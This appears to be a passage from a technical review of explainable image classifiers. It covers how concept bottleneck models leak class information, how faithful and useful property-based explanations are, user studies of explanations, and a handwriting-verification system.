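They first trained classifiers on the attributes that people had recorded for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas widely used bottleneck models reach more than 70%. An image network could exceed 37.5% because the labels contain mistakes, as only one person labelled each photograph, and because the network might detect degrees of a colour or shape that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

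The usual way of preparing the labels is part of the explanation. Koh and colleagues reduced the original 312 attributes to 112 and gave every photograph of a species the same labels, by majority vote. This removes some individual mistakes, but it also assigns a leg colour to a bird whose legs are hidden. The species labels differ from the labels for the individual photographs in about 18% of cases. A network can score well on the species labels by recognising the species from the head and then reporting its typical attributes. Rounding the network's attribute scores to yes or no does not prevent this, because the combination of 112 answers identifies the species.

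The researchers then checked whether the models' decisions depended only on the concept scores shown to the user. They trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the species from those scores. For a standard bottleneck, the probe's accuracy was only about one point below the model's own. They also tested *concept embedding models*, which store a list of numbers for each concept that the user does not see. With labels for individual photographs, such a model identified 67.5% of the birds. A probe on its concept scores identified only 52.2%, but a probe on the hidden lists identified 68.6%, so the information missing from the scores was in the lists.

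The scores themselves may also contain information that does not belong to the concept. A network that uses the whole photograph can predict "red wing" from the beak or the background. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues used networks whose features each depend on a small square of the image. They trained these on the species labels and measured how well a probe could identify the species from the concept scores:

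| Part of the image available to each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| most or all of it | concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55% |

Restricting the features to squares of 33 by 33 pixels reduced species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Most of the class information in the unrestricted scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area that shows the concept. Some of the loss will come from removing legitimate evidence, because a small square cannot show a bird's overall shape. The networks may also differ in more than the size of the squares, so the researchers do not treat the figures as an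 exact measure of how much each cause contributed.

The last row shows that joint training raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20.

Even with small squares, a concept score can depend on the wrong part of the bird. With species labels, the strongest response to a head concept was close to the head in 80% of cases, but the strongest response to a body concept was close to the body in only 18%. The network was often using the head as evidence for the colour of the body. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

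In a final test, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the network with small squares, the concept score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the concept embedding model, it fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed that model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen nearly the same reasons given for a different species.

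### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

Many recent systems that do without concept labels have an even simpler fault, which is that they can classify images accurately even when their concepts are meaningless or irrelevant. These systems start from a pretrained image network and ask a language model for a list of concepts, such as "has a long beak". In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with random strings of letters such as "yeoxs". The model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of 100 everyday categories. A list of Roman law terms worked equally well.

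The cause is elementary algebra. Let v be the list of numbers that the pretrained network produces for an image. The first stage multiplies v by a table of weights A to get the concept scores, and the second stage multiplies the scores by a table B to get the class scores:

class scores = B(Av) = (BA)v

The two tables combine into one, BA, so the model is equivalent to a classifier that works directly on v. With enough concepts, training can find a suitable B whatever A is supposed to represent. The concept names then don't affect the accuracy, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts are useful.

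Tapli and colleagues repaired this by adding a step to the first stage that sets negative values to zero, so that the tables no longer combine. Accuracy on ImageNet100 then dropped by about 25 points with meaningless concepts. The repaired model also lost some accuracy with sensible concepts, which suggests that earlier systems had avoided part of the loss of accuracy a bottleneck causes because they did not really have one.

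The paper also proposes a way to check a list of concepts before training. A suitable list should produce strong responses for a few concepts in each image, while an unsuitable one produces similar responses for all of them. The check calculates entropy over the 100 strongest concepts, which is at most ln 100, or 4.61, and lower values indicate a more suitable list. On ImageNet100, sensible concepts scored 3.66 and random strings 4.57. The difference was much smaller on the bird photographs, where human-labelled attributes scored 4.31 and random strings 4.55.

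### Precision and damaged images

Concept accuracy is misleading when most concepts are absent, just as accuracy was for a flow that never voted S. Suppose a picture shows five of 100 concepts, and a model marks five but gets only two of them right. The model is correct on 94 of the 100 yes-or-no judgements, yet three of the five reasons it gives the user are false.

Panousis and Marcos therefore developed a measure called Clarity that combines three quantities. The first is sparsity, the share of concepts that the model leaves unused for an image, which is 95% for the model above. The second is precision, here the share of marked concepts that are correct, which is 40% for the same model. The third is the accuracy of the final classification. A model needs all three to score well, so high accuracy cannot make up for incorrectly marked concepts.

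Applying the measure to a range of bottleneck models showed that high accuracy often came with lower precision. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how many of their stated concepts were correct. Models with more freedom to choose concepts that helped with the task tended to use more concepts that were not in the picture. Measuring precision requires reliable concept labels, however, and the bird audit shows how hard these are to obtain.

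All these tests used clean images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang, Prasse and colleagues tested three bottleneck models on damaged versions of the bird photographs and of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They used noise, fog, missing pixels and seven other kinds of corruption. The worst damage lowered accuracy by up to 66 points on ImageNet and 73 points on the birds.

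The explanations changed even more often than the answers. At the highest level of damage, the most active concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures and in 89% to 100% of bird pictures, depending on the model. The numbers from the underlying image network changed much less. In one model, the concept scores differ so little between images that the program divides them by a typical spread of about 0.00003 to make them usable. When some pixels were missing from a picture of a cockatoo, the score of its top concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After the division, the drop was from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an egret.

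Damage affects fixed transforms too, since a one-pixel gap can remove a loop. But a person can find that gap in the image and repeat the flood fill, whereas nobody can check by eye why a concept score has fallen by 0.00008. All three bottleneck models were also less accurate, on both clean and damaged images, than a simple classifier that used the same image network without concepts.

### Side channels, distillation and fewer concepts

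Developers have tried to recover the lost accuracy in several ways, with different effects on the explanation. One is a *side channel*, a set of extra unnamed numbers passed to the second stage along with the concept scores. The unexplained flow in the voting system is an example. A side channel reduces the pressure on the concepts to carry other information, so they may keep their meaning better. But Panousis and Marcos point out that it makes the model partly opaque, so a list of concepts no longer fully explains the decision. The user also needs to know how much the side channel contributed, which the voting system's explainability score is intended to show.

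A side channel may still be preferable to hidden leakage. Saralajew and colleagues accept Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier argument that some leakage can be necessary when the concepts do not fully determine the class. On the ideal digits, for example, loops and endpoints cannot separate a 2 from a 5 if they are used correctly. A model that separates them must use other information, which is easier to audit in a declared side channel than in small differences in a loop score.

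*Distillation* keeps a single path through the concepts. The developers first train an opaque classifier, the teacher, and then train the bottleneck to imitate its class scores as well as the correct labels. A teacher's scores contain more detail than a label, for instance that a certain 9 looks somewhat like a 4. The results of Tapli and colleagues show a modest gain:

| Data set | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with teacher | Opaque teacher |
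|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distillation closed about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. The choice of pretrained networks affected accuracy more. With the best combination, the bottleneck reached 96.14% on ImageNet100, compared with 96.56% for an opaque classifier on the same image network.

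An accuracy loss of 0.4 points looks very small, but it is unclear whether the resulting model's explanations are valid. In this design the teacher guides only the last stage, so it should not change the concept scores. It can still train that stage to exploit class information that has already leaked into the scores. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models need further tests for leakage. Until someone runs those tests, the figure measures the accuracy lost by adding a bottleneck, which is not necessarily the loss from requiring a valid explanation.

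Using fewer concepts makes the explanation shorter and leaves less room for irrelevant ones. Some systems have thousands of concepts, too many for anyone to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a large pool of unnamed patterns that a program has found in the image network's output. They then build up a small selection in rounds:

1. Compare the current bottleneck with an opaque teacher and find the images on which they differ most.
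2. Find the parts of those images that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
3. Add the pattern from those parts that best accounts for the remaining difference.

The final model considers concepts in the order the program selected them and can stop as soon as its confidence is high enough, so easy images need fewer concepts than hard ones. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the models stayed close to the accuracy of their teacher models while using roughly a tenth as many concepts as comparable systems.

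An automated procedure names the concepts only at the end, by testing what each pattern responds to. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. Selection by a teacher favours patterns that reproduce the teacher's decisions, including any that rely on the wrong cue, such as recognising a water bird by the water. A correct name would at least let a reviewer notice that reliance.

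Zhang and colleagues instead kept the concepts whose scores changed least when they damaged the images. Retraining the last stage on these concepts improved accuracy on damaged images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the birds. Random selections of the same size never helped. The model with the largest gain kept only a quarter of its concepts and lost half a point on clean images. Its explanations use fewer concepts, with steadier scores, though a steady score can still depend on the wrong part of the bird.

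## Whether property explanations help people

If a bird classifier uses only the beak but reports a red wing, its explanation sounds right but is false. Even a true explanation may not help the reader. An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to the reader, *faithful* if it correctly reports what the model used, and *useful* if people make better decisions with it than without it.

Each quality needs its own test. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people what they think of an explanation. They can test faithfulness without people by changing the model's input, as Saralajew and colleagues did when they blurred parts of birds in images. To measure usefulness, they have to compare the decisions of people who see the explanation with those of people who do not.

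"It has a loop at the bottom" is a plausible reason for calling a digit a 6, even if the classifier ignored the loop. If the classifier is a forest of 500 trees, a complete list of the tests it applied to the digit would be faithful to how it decided, but too long for anyone to use.

### Which parts of letters people use

A classifier's reasons should sound more natural if they name the properties that people themselves use to recognise letters. The psychologist Daniel Fiset and his colleagues looked for these properties in *Features for Identification of Uppercase and Lowercase Letters* (2008). They tested capital and small Arial letters at five levels of detail with a method called Bubbles, in which volunteers try to name a letter that they can see only through small windows, placed at random in each trial. If people recognise a C more often when a window shows one of its ends, that end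 must be helping them. Over many trials, the researchers can work out how much each part of a letter contributes.

Line endings were the most important feature for people identifying letters, and horizontal lines came second, according to *Why C is not G*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the study. The researchers also built an *ideal observer*, a program that makes the best use of all the visual information. It relied most on vertical lines and on curves that open upwards. Fiset and colleagues suggest that people favour line endings partly because they help identify letters and partly because human vision has a strong natural tendency to register them.

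The properties that sound most natural may therefore not be the most informative. The voting system's endpoint flow uses the part of a letter that people rely on most, but its vote for S has just over a quarter of the weight of the stroke flow's. A reader who sees "endpoint" in the explanation may overestimate how much it influenced the vote.

Line endings seem to matter less inside words. Rosa, Perea and Enneson (2016), in *The role of letter features in visual-word recognition*, asked people to decide whether a string of letters was a word. A preview with parts of the letters missing appeared for 50 milliseconds before the complete string. In the second experiment, people responded as quickly when the preview lacked line endings as when it was complete. They were slower when it lacked junctions, and slowest when it lacked the middles of the strokes.

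Rosa and colleagues also question how Fiset and colleagues grouped the parts. Fiset's team counted all line endings as one group but counted horizontals, verticals and each type of curve separately, which may have lowered the rank of the middles of strokes. Both teams used printed type, so the ranking could differ for handwriting.

People may also use features that have no simple name. In *General object-based features account for letter perception*, Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022) had 222 people search for the odd letter among five copies of another. A slow search means that the two letters look alike. The researchers compared these similarities with those inside two neural networks. A network trained on a thousand kinds of everyday objects matched people better than one trained only on letters, and a second task with 517 people gave much the same result. Janini and colleagues note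 that researchers have long struggled to explain letter similarity using features simple enough to name. Describing a 6 as "one loop, one endpoint" may therefore simplify how people recognise it.

### Explanations drawn as sketches

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, tested whether people can read an explanation made of strokes. Their program explains which of six expressions a classifier sees in a photograph of a face:

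1. A concept bottleneck model predicts facial muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and predicts the expression from them.
2. Heat maps show where in the photo the model found each movement.
3. The program traces fine lines in the photo, fades those in unimportant areas and places 24 curved strokes along the rest.
4. It adjusts the strokes 1,000 times, which takes about ten seconds.

The adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible:

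L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 · cos(s, y) + 0.01 · κ

A pretrained network represents the sketch, the photo's traced lines and the name of the predicted expression as lists of numbers, s, x and y. The more similar two lists are, the larger their cosine. κ measures how sharply the strokes bend, so the program searches for smooth strokes that resemble both the photo and the prediction.

The second term could make mistakes more convincing. If the classifier labels an angry face as happy, this term makes the sketch look happier. The term has a small weight, and the program drops it for the last 30% of the adjustments. But the sketch is still a post hoc explanation, which Zhang and colleagues call a rationalisation, because the classifier never uses the strokes.

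Of the 466 people recruited for the main study, 176 passed a test on recognising expressions and muscle movements. Each participant saw 72 images, including photos, heat maps, simple outlines and sketches. Each image appeared for 33 to 167 milliseconds, and the participant then named the expression and up to three movements. At 33 milliseconds, people agreed with the classifier more often after seeing an outline or a SketchXplain drawing than after seeing the photo. With more time, the photo did best. SketchXplain then helped people recall more of the movements than any other type of explanation, and heat maps without the photo helped least.

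The study measured how quickly a sketch conveys the classifier's answer, which is closest to a measure of plausibility. Participants counted as successful if they named the expression the classifier had predicted, even if that prediction was wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether sketches help people find the classifier's errors.

The researchers also tried the method on skin lesions, with four warning signs of melanoma as the concepts. They computed the training labels with fixed formulas, much like property transforms. One measure of an irregular border is P² / (4πA), where P is the lesion's perimeter and A its area. It is 1 for a circle, 1.27 for a square and higher for a ragged shape. The researchers interviewed ten people without clinical training. Some said the strokes helped them judge asymmetry and ragged borders, while one found a plain outline quicker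 to understand. These are opinions about the sketches, and the researchers did not report whether the participants' diagnoses became more accurate.

*SketchXAI* (Qu, Gryaditskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that does classify drawings from their strokes. It uses the shape, position and order of each stroke, and recognised 87.2% of drawings from 345 categories, compared with 85.3% for the best previous system tested. To explain what the classifier has learned, the program moves a drawing's strokes until the classifier recognises a chosen object.

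Almost any drawing could become "bread" this way. The researchers then found that many of the training drawings of bread resembled other things, such as shirts. The method was useful to them as developers, but they support its value as an explanation with examples, not a user study.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people make decisions. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, mostly using photographs of birds. They left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

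In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In the other, they saw four predictions, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column gives the results for images that the classifier had recognised correctly:

| Type of explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
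|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM: post hoc heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet: heat map whose values the classifier adds up | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet: matches with parts of training images | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree: decision tree of such matches | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every type of explanation. The last three models are explainable by construction, but this gave them no consistent advantage. People believed fewer wrong predictions with all three than with the post hoc heat map, but did worse with them when choosing among four options. The explanations helped little when the classifier was wrong, which is when people most needed them. In those cases, participants picked the right option 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

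A reader can also interpret a faithful explanation differently from how the model uses it. ProtoTree classifies a photo by how similar its parts are to parts of training images. Participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores, so they could not confirm its reasons by looking. An explanation such as "due to the corner property" has the same weakness if the detector marks places that a person would not call corners.

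*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the models' similarity scores and not presenting the matches the way the models use them. The full explanations might have worked better, but the full ProtoTree, which has 511 decision points, overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. Participants therefore made only the last two decisions themselves.

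A more basic limit is that HIVE had no group without explanations. Without species names, such a group would have had no basis for judging the classifier's predictions. The study therefore shows how well people can use an explanation to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but not whether they do better with an explanation than without one.

Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one such as driving. The voting system's ten named flows lose 1.3 to 2.5 points of accuracy on MNIST, well below both thresholds. But these thresholds are stated preferences, and the participants had just believed most of the wrong predictions.

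In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) directly compared the effects of more and less explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Participants saw a model with either two features or eight, and some saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

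People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely than others followed the eight-feature model, whose workings were hidden. Following the two-feature model would have helped on ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants.

The model predicted far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The weights were a completely faithful explanation, since they were the model itself, and they showed the cause of the error.

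Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost removed the difference. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. A program that reads handwriting could apply both findings by flagging unusual characters and asking for the user's reading before showing its own.

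### Forensic handwriting comparison

In court, a handwriting examiner has to justify a conclusion to people who cannot judge the handwriting themselves. *Explanation based Handwriting Verification* describes its system for the word "and" with this use in mind. Its data section reports 15,518 samples by 1,567 writers, though its abstract gives 13,700 samples. Eighty-nine examiners did most of the labelling for the 15 features, and two specialists in questioned documents checked the labels.

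Several features are strokes and loops. The upright stroke of the d, for instance, can be missing, retraced or looped. The network recognises some features much better than others. The last column shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the most common value:

| Feature | Network | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Pen pressure | 98.0% | 59.4% |
| Entry stroke of the a | 97.0% | 94.3% |
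| Upright stroke of the d | 85.9% | 49.6% |
| Slant | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Exit stroke of the d | 65.6% | 44.0% |

For each of the 15 features, the network assigns a probability to every possible value. The program calculates the cosine similarity between two samples' probabilities for each feature, averages the 15 results and decides "same writer" if the average exceeds a threshold. With writers not in the training data, it correctly classified 70.8% of pairs by the same writer and 93.5% of pairs by different writers. The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 94.3%, which cannot be an average of these figures because it is higher than both. The separate figures matter more, because calling two different writers the same could implicate an innocent person.

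An examiner receives the similarity of each feature as well as the total. In one example, the total for two writers was only 0.38, largely because of the letter case and the upright and exit strokes of the d. The examiner can check both d's, which is worthwhile because the network gets the exit stroke wrong about a third of the time. If its errors on the two samples are independent, it classifies both exit strokes correctly in only 43% of pairs.

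A high similarity needs checking too. If the network gives "regular" and "irregular" a probability of 0.5 each for both samples, the cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, although these probabilities don't indicate which value either sample has. The report would be clearer if it showed the predicted values and their probabilities beside the similarity.

The average also treats common and rare features alike. About 94% of samples have no entry stroke on the a, so two samples picked at random agree on this 89% of the time. Only 7% have a looped stem on the a, and two random samples would both have one about 0.5% of the time. A shared loop is therefore much stronger evidence. The paper's second method can take this into account by using a *likelihood ratio*:

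LR = P(differences | same writer) / P(differences | different writers)

A ratio of 10 means the observed pattern of matches and differences is ten times as probable if one person wrote both samples as it is if different people wrote them. This ratio suits a court better than an average similarity, but on new writers the ratio method wrongly matched 12.7% of pairs of samples by different writers, while the average similarity wrongly matched 6.5%.

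The explanations are faithful in an important respect, because both methods base their verdicts only on the 15 feature outputs. The network is also never trained on whether two samples have the same writer, so training does not reward leakage of the writer's identity. But it is trained to redraw each sample, which could bring other details of the handwriting into the probabilities. The researchers measured the accuracy of the features and the verdicts, but did not test whether examiners reach better conclusions with the report or whether jurors understand it.

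### The missing test of the voting system

Whitten and colleagues report no test with users in their 2024 paper on the voting system. They measured its accuracy and explainability score, but neither shows whether anyone benefits from a sentence that lists properties.

An experiment to find out would need characters that participants cannot read at a glance. Burmese digits would suit people who don't know the script, with a chart of the ten digits for reference. Everyone would see the same images and the same answers from the system, half of them wrong. Only the explanation would differ between five randomly assigned groups:

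- no explanation
- the present kind of sentence, which only names properties
- a sentence with values and positions, such as "one loop, at the lower left"
- a sentence that belongs to a different image
- similar training examples

The sentence from a different image serves as a placebo. If it persuades people as well as the real one does, they are responding to being given a reason rather than to its content. The researchers would record both how many wrong answers each group rejects and how many right answers it accepts, since a person who rejects every answer also catches every mistake. They would ask about plausibility separately. Half of each group would give their own reading of the image before seeing the system's.

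The results of Kim and colleagues help to set the size of the groups. Their participants' scores on wrong predictions had a standard deviation of about 30 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 10² ≈ 141 people

Five groups would need about 700 people. One of the HIVE studies cost $70 for 50 participants, so paying 700 people at that rate would cost about $1,000.

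A second experiment should use the systems' normal error rates and compare people who have the property-based system with people who have the more accurate raw-input classifier and no explanation. With convolutional networks on MNIST, the system using the ten named flows makes 270 mistakes and the raw-input classifier makes 60. To match the uncorrected raw-input classifier, users of the named flows would have to correct 210 mistakes, or 78%, without rejecting any right answers. In HIVE's bird studies, participants rejected between 33% and 46% of wrong predictions, and between 24% and 34% of right ones.
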